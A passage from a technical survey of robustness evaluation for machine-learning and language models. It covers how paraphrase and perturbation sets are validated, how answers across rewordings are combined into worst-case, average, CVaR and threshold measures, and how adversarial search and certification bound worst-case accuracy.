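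The judges rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Changes made by TextFooler averaged 3.28 and those made by GeneticAttack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Several earlier studies had asked only whether the original and changed texts were similar. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar if they differ by only a few words, even when those words reverse the meaning.

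Tightening TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgment and adding a grammar checker cut the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, since a strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms. Still, much of the weakness originally reported seems to have come from changes that people would not accept. Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but GeneticAttack's search method did better under equal limits.

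*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also reports that, for every attack it covers, crowd workers tended to disagree that the substituted word kept the original word's meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding sentence. Some of these attacks used a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, but opposites such as "good" and "bad" often fit the same sentence equally well.

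A search for errors also tends to pick out invalid changes. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences that a search had produced to expose the model's weakness. A reasonable model is more likely to change its answer when the meaning has changed, so a random sample of all rewordings can contain a smaller share of invalid changes than the rewordings that caused errors.

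A change that preserves the meaning of an input can still change the right answer. Morris and colleagues point out that if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the answer. Romanou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a valid change as one that keeps the task's expected answer the same and retains the information needed to reach it.

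### How recent studies check their rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and passed them through three filters. The first discarded a paraphrase if 80% or more of the words in the shorter text also appeared in the longer one, because near-copies test very little. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions had the same meaning. Finally, a separate model scored whether each question followed from the other (entailment), and both scores had to be at least 0.75.

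Five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of 1,252 pairs asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic pipeline on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 94.6% to 98.0% for the other three benchmarks. When the researchers also required a second judge model to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7%.

Romanou and colleagues focused their checks on the four changes most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted common words such as "of", merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 2,400 changed questions and found crucial information lost or altered in five, so the study reports that 99.8% of the questions kept their crucial information. In some of the five, the change had broken up a phrase like "greater than" or removed a small word linking two quantities.

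Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94.0% of items. If GPT-5 approved nearly every item in that sample, as it did overall, then almost all the disagreements were over items the experts rejected, which means they rejected about 6%. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the experts agreed with one another on only 89.2% of items. But the 99.8% is GPT-5's estimate, and the human figure was probably lower.

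Thakur and colleagues asked their validator model whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the new version. This is a good question because it catches missing information as well as altered numbers. However, some of their changes, such as removing content and adding ambiguity, are hard for the validator to judge, and they had no human comparison for its judgments.

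Li and colleagues found direct evidence that model judges can be too lenient. They had people and language models score two rewriting methods for how well each preserved a question. On psychology questions, four groups of people gave the weaker method average scores between 1.3 and 2.8, and the better one between 4.3 and 4.7. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B gave the weaker method between 3.7 and 3.9, and none scored the two methods more than half a point apart. The contrast was smaller in mathematics, and newer models may judge better.

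Li and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no judge. They take questions that all the models answer correctly, reword them, and see whether a strong model still gets them right. A pass suggests that the rewording kept the right answer the same, but a failure is ambiguous because the strong model may have answered a valid rewording wrongly.

Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to replace words with synonyms but preserve technical terms, and they report no human check of its output. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original question tests whether someone knows the name of Maslow's theory, but the new version no longer contains that name. Synonym swaps lowered accuracy on that benchmark by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for changes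 to sentence structure. Lost terminology may explain part of the difference.

### How a few invalid rewordings distort the result

Suppose that 2% of rewordings are invalid, meaning that they change the right answer, and that each question has 20 rewordings. If the invalid ones are spread randomly across questions, the chance that a question has at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With five rewordings per question, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If the invalid ones cluster in a few badly worded questions, fewer questions are affected.

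Suppose a model has 93% clean accuracy and its results never depend on wording, but each rewording has an independent 2% chance of changing the right answer. When this happens on a question the model can solve, the model gives the new right answer and the evaluator marks it wrong. With 20 rewordings per question, its measured worst-case accuracy is 0.93 × 0.98²⁰, or 62%, an apparent gap of 31 points. Its average accuracy over the rewordings is 0.93 × 0.98, or 91%, a gap of only 2 points. The worst-case gap is larger because a single invalid rewording fails the whole question, whereas in the average it counts for a twentieth of a question.

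This matters for the results of Thakur and colleagues, who had an average of 20.2 surviving rewordings per problem. With 20 per problem, an invalid rate of a little over 4% could produce Phi-4's entire drop from 93.4% to 38.2% on school mathematics without any real errors. Invalid rewordings probably don't explain the whole drop, because the models also lost 11.7% of their right answers when given extra whitespace, which can hardly change an answer. But we can't tell how much of the drop is real without a human check of the rewordings.

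The choice of checking models also affected the result. In the main set-up, answers to an average of 45.9% of problems went from right to wrong under at least one rewording. When a different model did both the validating and the grading, the figure was 36.2%. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

*Same Question, Different Answers* had better checks, but the same arithmetic applies. Its GSM8K questions averaged 8.44 paraphrases each. If the 7.6% disagreement with annotators came entirely from invalid paraphrases that the filters let through, about 49% of questions would have at least one. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge hardly changed the results for weak models but noticeably affected some strong ones. The share of questions on which the original wording and the majority of versions gave different results fell from 3.1% to 2.0%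 for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. A strong model makes few real errors, so invalid paraphrases can account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

Having people check every rewording takes a lot of work, but they could start with the ones that caused errors. Phi-4 went from right to wrong on 276 of 500 school mathematics problems. Checking one failed rewording for each would take 276 judgments, fewer than the 380 that annotators made on GSM8K for *Same Question, Different Answers*. If a failed rewording was invalid, the checker would move on to that problem's next failed rewording.

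### Sets too mild to find errors

Strict filtering can also hide errors. A judge model may reject a valid but unusual wording because it misreads it, and the models under test may well misread the same wording. The filter then removes cases that would have exposed an error. The risk is greatest when the models are closely related, and in *Same Question, Different Answers* GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged them and was also one of the models under test. The researchers call their results a conservative lower bound because their paraphrases cover only part of the variety in real questions. That is reasonable if only missing wordings are considered, but invalid paraphrases push the estimate too high.

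Paraphrases written by a model may also be too easy. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write theirs, and about 98% of experts' quality ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Most models lost little accuracy on them, and some gained. The models may be robust to paraphrase, but Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o could have made the questions easier by standardising the language or producing the kind of text that models handle well. Testing with paraphrases written by people would help distinguish the two explanations.

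Using too few changes can also hide errors. Thakur and colleagues found that one random rewording revealed only 30% of the problems on which correctness changed under their full set of rewordings, while five revealed 74%. Adding rewordings also adds invalid ones, so some of that increase may be spurious.

Leaving out a single prompt can matter just as much. One of the ten prompts that Nalbandyan and colleagues chose told the model to reply with only a single letter, and then to conclude with a sentence naming the best answer. Every model's accuracy dropped sharply on two benchmarks, and the team excluded the prompt from further analysis to avoid exaggerated claims. The exclusion is defensible because the instruction contradicts itself and may discourage the model from working through the problem. But the difference between the best and worst prompt depends heavily on such outliers, so testers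 should set their rules for excluding changes before they see the scores. Dropping whichever change lowers accuracy the most would make any model look more stable.

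## Turning many answers into one measure: worst case, average and tail

After checking the rewordings, an evaluator runs the model on all of them and marks each answer right or wrong. The evaluator then turns the several marks per question into one figure, and how this is done can matter more than which model is tested. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier whose accuracy on unchanged images is 0.05 points above its average accuracy under random changes and 93 points above its accuracy under changes chosen to cause errors.

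A made-up example makes the methods easier to compare. A model answers 100 questions, each in its original wording and four others:

| Questions | Original wording | Four other wordings | Share of the five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | all right | 1 |
| 12 | right | two right, two wrong | 0.6 |
| 6 | wrong | two right, two wrong | 0.4 |
| 12 | wrong | all wrong | 0 |

Suppose there are N questions, each with an original wording (j = 0) and m changed wordings (j = 1, ..., m). Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise. Let p_i be the share of all m + 1 wordings of question i that the model answers correctly.

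### Average, worst case and best case

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_{i0}$ | Right on the original | 82% |
| Average perturbed accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$ | Right on a random question in a random wording | 79.6% |
| Worst-case accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j Y_{ij}$ | Right on every wording | 70% |
| Best-case accuracy | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j Y_{ij}$ | Right on at least one wording | 88% |

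The average depends on how common each wording is. The 79.6% average gives all five wordings equal weight. Without the original wording it is 79.0%, and if half of users wrote the original it would be 80.5%. The worst case has no weights, so a failure on a wording that one user in a million would choose counts as much as a failure on the most common one.

The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. The model in the example gives 102 wrong answers out of 500, so its average accuracy is 79.6% however those errors are spread across the questions. Worst-case accuracy would be 0% if every question had at least one wrong answer, and 79% if the wrong answers fell on as few questions as possible.

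Guessing inflates best-case accuracy. On questions with four options, a model that guesses afresh each time gets at least one of five wordings right with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. With 21 wordings the figure is 99.8%. A high value on a multiple-choice test may therefore reflect little knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* treats best-case accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what a model knows, and it avoids most of this problem by using open-ended questions.

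An evaluator can also look for the wording that gives the lowest score on the whole test, instead of the worst wording of each question. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) describes one such measure, the performance spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores across prompt templates. Romanou and colleagues similarly report the largest drop from clean accuracy under any one type of change. In the example, if the failures are spread evenly across the changed wordings, the model scores 79% on each and the largest drop is 3 points. If the same two wordings cause all the failures on the 18 unstable questions, the model scores 70% on both and the largest drop is 12 points. Worst-case accuracy is 70% in either case. The scores per template matter more to a company that will use one template for every request, while the scores per question matter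 more if each user words a request differently.

### Lost and gained answers

Thakur and colleagues sort questions into four groups, whose shares add up to 1. The model can be right on every wording (s), right on the original but wrong on some other wording (lost, l), wrong on the original but right on some other wording (gained, g), or wrong on every wording (w). The reported score on the original wording counts the first two groups. The worst case counts only the first, and the best case counts all but the last:

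$$\text{reported}=s+l,\qquad \text{worst}=s,\qquad \text{best}=s+l+g$$

Substituting the first equation into the other two gives

$$\text{worst}=\text{reported}-l,\qquad \text{best}=\text{reported}+g$$

In the example these are 82 − 12 = 70 and 82 + 6 = 88.

Since l and g cannot be negative, worst ≤ reported ≤ best for any model on any test, as long as the set includes the original, which boundary risk also requires. *Same Question, Different Answers* includes the original and reports the result that all-wordings accuracy is lower than original accuracy and best-case accuracy is higher. That order follows from the definitions, but the sizes of the differences are empirical evidence, as is the paper's finding that average accuracy stays close to original accuracy.

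Comparing l with g can also mislead, because a strong model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Thakur and colleagues found that strong models lose many more questions than they gain, and concluded that the best models' scores depend most on the wording they happened to receive. But the same pattern can appear when the original wording gives a model no advantage. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on any question in any wording. With the original and 20 other wordings, it loses 0.9 − 0.9²¹, or 79% of questions, and gains about 10%, while its average accuracy stays at 90%. To find out whether the original wordings favour a model, an evaluator can compare clean accuracy with the average over the changed wordings.

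Flip rates depend on what the evaluator counts and divides by:

| What counts as a flip | Divided by | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question with at least one changed result | All 100 questions | 12% | 6% |
| A question with at least one changed result | The 82 questions right, or 18 wrong, on the original | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| A single answer that differs in correctness from the original | All 400 answers to changed wordings | 6% | 3% |
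| A majority of the five answers that differs in correctness from the original | All 100 questions | 0% | 0% |

Thakur and colleagues use the first row for their main figures because its shared denominator makes the identities hold. The second row shows that a wrong answer in the example is more than twice as likely as a right one to change under some rewording. The third row breaks down the average over the changed wordings, 82 − 6 + 3 = 79. Gains and losses cancel in that sum. If 12 questions had gained instead of 6, and only 6 had been wrong throughout, the average would have equalled clean accuracy, although the model's correctness would have varied on 24 questions.

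The last row resembles the flip rates in *Same Question, Different Answers*, which compare the original answer with the most common answer across all wordings. This comparison can miss a lot of variation. In the example, 18 questions have mixed results, but none counts as a flip. The most common answer can also be right when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers differ from one another. Six questions in the example have two right answers and three wrong ones. If the three wrong answers to each were all different, these questions would count as right, and majority-vote accuracy would be 88% instead of 82%.

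The paper's "mismatch rate" can be high even when few answers switch between right and wrong. It is the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording and the majority answer get different labels, and on factual questions the labels are correct, incorrect and not attempted. One small model had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on a test where its accuracy was 1.1% on the original wordings and 0.6% by majority vote. At most 1.7% of questions can have switched between right and wrong, so nearly all the mismatches were between wrong answers and refusals to answer. The paper attributes small accuracy changes alongside high mismatch rates to right and wrong answers offsetting each other, but such offsetting can explain very little of this model's mismatch rate.

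Measures based on right and wrong marks also treat all wrong answers alike. As Chatterjee and colleagues point out, they cannot separate a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Their index, POSIX, ignores correctness and compares probabilities instead. Suppose wording x_j of a question produces response y_j, which has L_j tokens (words or pieces of words), and x_i is another wording of the same question. The index starts from

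$$\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

The index measures how much the probability of a response changes, per token, when another wording of the question replaces the one that produced it. The evaluator averages this change over all ordered pairs of different wordings and then over all questions. A model can score above zero even if it gives the same response to every wording, because the probability of that response may vary. Computing the index requires access to the model's probabilities.

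### Measures between the average and the worst case

For each question, p_i estimates probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model is right in a randomly chosen wording. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it slightly differently, as the probability that the model's answer matches its answer to the original wording. Under this prediction-change definition, a repeated mistake counts as robust. If the example consists of yes-or-no questions, the model repeats its original answer 92.8% of the time but is right only 79.6% of the time.

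When the evaluator marks against the right answers, averaging probabilistic robustness over all questions simply gives average perturbed accuracy. To keep information about individual questions, Robey and colleagues set a tolerance ρ and count the questions on which the model is right for at least a share 1 − ρ of changes:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[p_i\ge 1-\rho\big]$$

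In the example, this is 70% for any ρ below 0.4, 82% from 0.4 and 88% from 0.6. With only five wordings, one failure is 20% of the changes, so any tolerance below 0.2 requires all five answers to be correct. Robey and colleagues drew 100 random changes for each image, which allows one failure at ρ = 0.01. A threshold also ignores how far a question exceeds it, so at ρ = 0.1 a question with 11% failures counts the same as one with 100%.

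Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst share α of changes. For a loss ℓ(δ) under change δ, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(\ell(\delta)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. Notation varies. Robey and colleagues use the share they leave out as the subscript, so their CVaR₀.₉₅ is the mean loss over the worst 5%.

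In the example, α = 0.6 averages the loss over the worst three of the five wordings. The 70 stable questions have a loss of 0, the 12 questions with two failures have a loss of 2/3, and the remaining 18 have a loss of 1. The mean across all questions is 26%, which is between the average error of 20.4% and the worst-case error of 30%. At α = 0.4, which covers the worst two wordings, CVaR equals the worst-case error of 30% because every unstable question has at least two failures.

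If a loss can only be 0 or 1, CVaR for a question is just its failure rate divided by α, capped at 1. CVaR is more useful when some errors are worse than others. A model that estimates distances may be one metre out under most changes and fifty metres out under a few, and CVaR measures how bad those few errors are. Robey and colleagues also use it in training because, unlike a pass-or-fail threshold, it varies smoothly enough for standard optimisation methods.

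Their results on CIFAR-10 show how much the measures can differ. The changes were uniformly random shifts of up to 8/255 per pixel, except in the last column, which gives accuracy under an attack that searched within the same limit. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Clean | Average | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.01 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
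| Against attacks | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The ordinary model scores higher than the attack-trained one at ρ = 0.05 but lower at ρ = 0.01. The model trained for probabilistic robustness scores highest at all three tolerances and lowest under attack. Someone who says only that a model is "robust" could mean any of these columns.

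### Relative drops

Some studies divide the loss of accuracy by the original score. This performance drop rate is

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy on changed inputs}}{\text{accuracy on originals}}$$

In the example, the relative drop is 1 − 79/82, or 3.7%. Dividing by the original accuracy makes the same loss in percentage points look smaller for a stronger model. A fall from 95% to 90% is a relative drop of 5.3%, while a fall from 40% to 35% is a relative drop of 12.5%. Yet the first model now makes twice as many errors, and the second only about 8% more.

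In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) found further problems with averaging per-question rates. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7, so a few large improvements can dominate the average. If the model was wrong on the original question and right on some changed versions, calculating the rate requires dividing by zero, and researchers have usually dropped such questions. In the example, dropping them removes all six questions on which accuracy rose. The 12 on which it fell have a rate of 0.5 each, and the average over the remaining 94 questions is 6.4%, well above the 3.7% for the whole test.

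They propose using Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. With a for the score on the original and b for the average score on the changed versions, they divide it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1:

$$\tilde H=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{b}-\arcsin\sqrt{a}\right)$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives an h of −0.5, and the reverse gives 0.5. In the example, each of the 12 questions that lost also scores −0.5 and each of the 6 that gained scores 0.5. The mean is −0.03, but the mean of the absolute values is 0.09. Reporting both reveals gains and losses that cancel in the mean, which Ackerman and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. However, most readers would need an explanation of what an h of 0.09 means, but not of "12 lost and 6 gained".

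### The share of variance due to wording

Romanou and colleagues ask how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from differences between questions and how much from differences between wordings of the same question. Marks of 0 and 1 with mean p have variance p(1 − p). Writing p̄ for the average of the p_i, the total variance is p̄ − p̄². Adding and subtracting the mean of the p_i² splits it in two:

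$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2-\bar p^2\Big)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. In the example, the total is 0.796 × 0.204, or 0.1624. The 18 unstable questions each contribute 0.24 to the sum, which makes the second part 0.0432. Wording therefore accounts for about 27% of the variance.

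The share can be high even when few answers are unstable. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in all five wordings and the other two right in three of the five. Its worst-case accuracy is 98%, but wording accounts for 60% of its variance because the questions hardly differ in difficulty. The share also doesn't show whether rewording helps or hurts, since it would be the same if every flip were an improvement on the original. It is best read alongside average accuracy or the value of the second part by itself.

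The score also includes chance variation, because a model may answer the same wording differently on two runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe their figure as an upper bound on the share due to wording. With repeated runs, an evaluator could measure variation between runs as a third part. For a whole set of benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each part across the benchmarks before dividing, so benchmarks with more variance count for more.

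### The worst case falls as wordings are added

Each extra wording can turn a success in the worst case into a failure, but never the reverse. The best case can only rise. If a model is right on the original and on c of the m changed wordings of a question, the probability that it is also right on k changed wordings drawn at random is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

*WRIT* (2026) uses this formula for repeated attempts by AI agents, and it works equally well for rewordings. For the best case, a question that the model gets wrong in its original wording has a probability of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) of at least one success among k changed wordings. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the matching estimator for repeated attempts. Applied to the example, with the original always in the set, the formulas give:

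| Changed wordings drawn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy | 82% | 76% | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| Average over all wordings used | 82% | 80.5% | 80% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Best-case accuracy | 82% | 85% | 87% | 88% | 88% |

The average settles quickly. The worst case stops falling in this example only because there are no rare failures. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing on each wording of a question, it gets the original and three rewordings right with probability 0.98⁴, or 92%. With 92 rewordings, the probability is 15%. Thakur and colleagues had between 3 and 92 valid rewordings per problem, and more on their multiple-choice test than on school mathematics, so the worst cases for the two tests are not directly comparable. Evaluators can solve this by choosing the same k for every question and using the formula to estimate the worst case at that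 k.

Multiplying average accuracies is a poor way to estimate how often a model answers several wordings of a question correctly. Raising the average accuracy of 79.6% to the fifth power gives 32%, but this assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the evaluator draws five wordings of each question with replacement, the expected share of questions with five right answers in the example is the mean of p_i⁵, which is 71%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that the mean of the kth powers is at least the kth power of the mean. The difference is large when a model's failures are concentrated in particular questions.

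### Which measure suits which decision

Proponents of the worst case argue that a good average doesn't protect a system when someone else picks the input, since a spammer, for example, needs only one version of a message to get through. The argument also applies when there is no attacker, because many high-stakes processes need the same result however a person words a request, as *Same Question, Different Answers* notes. Romanou and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues, who argue that worst-case performance across prompts is a more informative lower bound on a model's capability than the average. That bound holds only for the prompts tested, since another prompt could lower it.

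Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case methods give too much weight to rare events. They support this with a result for two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre in d dimensions. If a linear classifier is allowed to fail on a fixed share of random changes, however small, the gap between its lowest achievable risk and the lowest possible standard risk is of order 1/√d and so shrinks as d grows, but a gap remains if no failures are allowed. They also show that for some learning problems, a small tolerance greatly reduces the number of training examples needed.

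In many dimensions, a random change of a given length moves an input only about 1/√d of that length towards a particular boundary, where d is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical random change moves it about one fifty-fifth as far towards the boundary as a change of the same length aimed straight at it. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a weak requirement, which is partly why it is easy to combine with high accuracy. Settling for it makes sense when changes really are random, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker, as the model with 0.71% accuracy under attack shows.

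Zhao draws on safety engineering, where engineers usually set an acceptable limit on the probability of failure rather than require it to be zero. One such limit is the maximum probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system fails when it has to act. Zhao argues that in a setting without attackers, it is enough to keep the risk from changed inputs below such a limit, and that worst-case measures belong to security. The argument is sound if the distribution of changes in the test matches the one in use and the evaluator marks against the right answers.

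Average perturbed accuracy with realistic weights is the right measure for predicting how many requests will fail. A promise about individual questions, such as "at least 95% of rewordings get the right answer", needs the thresholded form. CVaR suits decisions in which a few very harmful errors matter most. Best-case accuracy is useful to a user who can recognise a right answer and is willing to try again, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warns that success in at least one of several attempts neither predicts nor limits performance after further training.

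Some decisions have a minimum standard. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a program that sorts mail by reading handwriting. If more than 5% of its answers are wrong, the mistakes cost more than the program saves. They measure accuracy a(δ) at each size of change δ, count it as zero below a chosen minimum τ, and average over the probability p(δ) of each size:

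$$R_\tau=\int a(\delta)\,\mathbf{1}\big[a(\delta)\ge\tau\big]\,p(\delta)\,d\delta$$

With the minimum acceptable accuracy set at 70%, an image classifier trained against small attacks scored higher than classifiers trained against larger ones. The others had given up accuracy on small changes to gain accuracy on large ones, where they still fell below 70%. The minimum has to be chosen for the intended use, because the paper's default for 1,000 classes is 1.7%, too low for almost any practical purpose.

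The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, with the same wording each time. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success but second on the estimated probability of succeeding 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once (93.89%), but its estimated probability of 20 successes in a row was 17.60%. Kimi-K3 might suit a company that can check each result and retry, but it is a poor choice for running the same task unattended every day.

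## Searching for the worst case

A CIFAR-10 image file stores 3,072 whole numbers, each from 0 to 255. If each number may change by up to 8 in either direction, it can take up to 17 values, so the image has up to 17^3072 allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Nobody can run a model on all of them, so testers search for one that causes an error.

If the search finds an allowed version of an image that the model gets wrong, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on that version, as long as the change preserves the correct label. If the search finds nothing, either no allowed version causes an error or the search missed one that does. The images with no error found therefore include all those the model gets right under every allowed change, and perhaps others. Measured worst-case accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy for the images tested, and the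 measured gap between test accuracy and worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on the true gap.

Unlike sampling error, the error from a weak search always flatters the model, and testing more images doesn't reduce it. Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that search:

$$\text{obscurity}=\text{true adversarial risk}-\text{adversarial risk the search measures}$$

If a search breaks 25% of images and a perfect search would break all of them, the obscurity is 75 points.

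### How a search works

The usual method for images follows the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the model's output. Let s_j(x) be the model's score for class j, and y the right class. One suitable loss is the best wrong score minus the right one:

$$\ell(x)=\max_{j\neq y}s_j(x)-s_y(x)$$

The model errs when this is above zero. The search starts at a random point within the limit and repeatedly takes a small step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

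$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\nabla\ell(x_t)\big)$$

Π moves the result back inside the limit. If a pixel started at 100 and may change by up to 8, Π moves a value of 111 back to 108. Testers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD. It can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an error exists elsewhere, so testers restart it from other random points. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more starting points work well. With a limit of 8/255, such searches usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one model needed a million.

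Goodfellow and colleagues changed the handwritten 3s and 7s in a single full step. This reached the exact worst case for their logistic regression because its gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single step can miss errors that many small steps would find.

Some searches don't use gradients, which may be unavailable to the tester, as with a commercial model behind a website, or useless. If a model rounds its input, for example, a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which nudges every pixel up or down at random, measures the loss, and measures it again with every nudge reversed. The difference between the two losses shows whether that direction helps, and averaging over many random directions gives an approximate gradient. Other methods need only the model's final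 answer. All of these methods are slow, and Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for them to take more than 100,000 runs of the model.

Different searches find different errors, so an image should count as right only if none of them makes the model misclassify it. If one search causes errors on 20 of 100 correctly classified images and another on a different 20, accuracy is 80% under either search alone but 60% under both. AutoAttack, a standard package of four searches, works this way, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, uses it for every entry. A demonstration in the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* reproduces, tests one model on 50 images, of which it gets 46 right, or 92%. The first search causes errors on 19 of these, leaving 54%, and the second on one more, leaving 52%. The full AutoAttack is a stronger search, but it gives the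 same model 59.53% on the whole test set. This figure is higher because the 52% is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy only for the 50 images tested, and a sample that small has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Searching through rewordings

If the perturbation set is a list of twenty rewordings, a tester can run all of them and find the exact worst case on that list, apart from variation between runs. A list can also approximate the set of small rotations and shifts of an image. Rotating in one-degree steps up to 30 degrees either way, combined with whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, gives 2,989 versions.

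Listing every version of an input becomes impractical when changes can be combined. If each of 20 words in a question has five acceptable synonyms, the question has 6²⁰ versions, nearly four quadrillion. A greedy search tries each of the 100 single swaps, keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the right answer, and continues from there. Even if it changes all 20 words, it needs only 1,050 runs of the model. However, it can miss an error that requires two swaps if neither has much effect alone. Keeping several promising versions at each round makes this less likely, but the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

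### Proving that no error exists

Certification tries to prove that no allowed change causes an error. One common approach replaces the exact set of outputs the model could produce with a larger set that is easier to calculate. The image is certified if the larger set contains no wrong answer. Otherwise the result is undecided, because the model may be unable to produce any of the wrong answers in that set.

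For example, suppose a model computes u = a + b and v = a − b from two pixels, and is right whenever u + v is above zero. On the original image, u + v is 0.3, and each pixel may move by 0.1. A verifier that treats u and v separately allows each to move by 0.2, so it places u + v between −0.1 and 0.7 and cannot certify the image. But u + v equals 2a, which stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so the model is right under every allowed change.

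Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a search supplies the upper one. Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 images right, a search breaks 400 of these, and a verifier certifies 350:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 80 |
| Right at first, but the search found an error | 400 |
| No error found and no proof | 170 |
| Certified | 350 |

Worst-case accuracy is between 35%, if all 170 undecided images have errors that the search missed, and 52%, if none do. This is 40 to 57 points below the test accuracy of 92%. A better search or a better verifier would narrow the range. If an image appears in both the second and the last row, one of the two programs has a bug. The range applies only to these 1,000 images, and sampling error widens it by about 3 points at each end for the population they came from.

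The lower bound can be wrong for two reasons. Some certificates prove only that the model's answer stays the same, so the tester must not count images whose stable answer is wrong. And some methods described as giving a lower bound only estimate one. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) bracket the distance to the nearest error instead of accuracy at a fixed limit. The distance to any error the search finds is an upper bound. For the lower end they use CLEVER, which measures how steeply the model's output changes at sampled points and extrapolates to the steepest slope. They acknowledge that the result is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

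RobustBench includes one model with both a proven accuracy and an accuracy measured under attack, a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Its designers proved that its worst-case accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the worst case is known to within half a point. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, only about 12 points higher. This small gap is little evidence of a good model, because an ordinary model classifies 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly.

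Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and that verifying even a modest ordinary network often takes too much computation. A proof also covers only the images it was made for. For most large models, the tester has only the upper bound found by searching, and how tight that bound is depends on how good the search is.

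### Models that are hard to search

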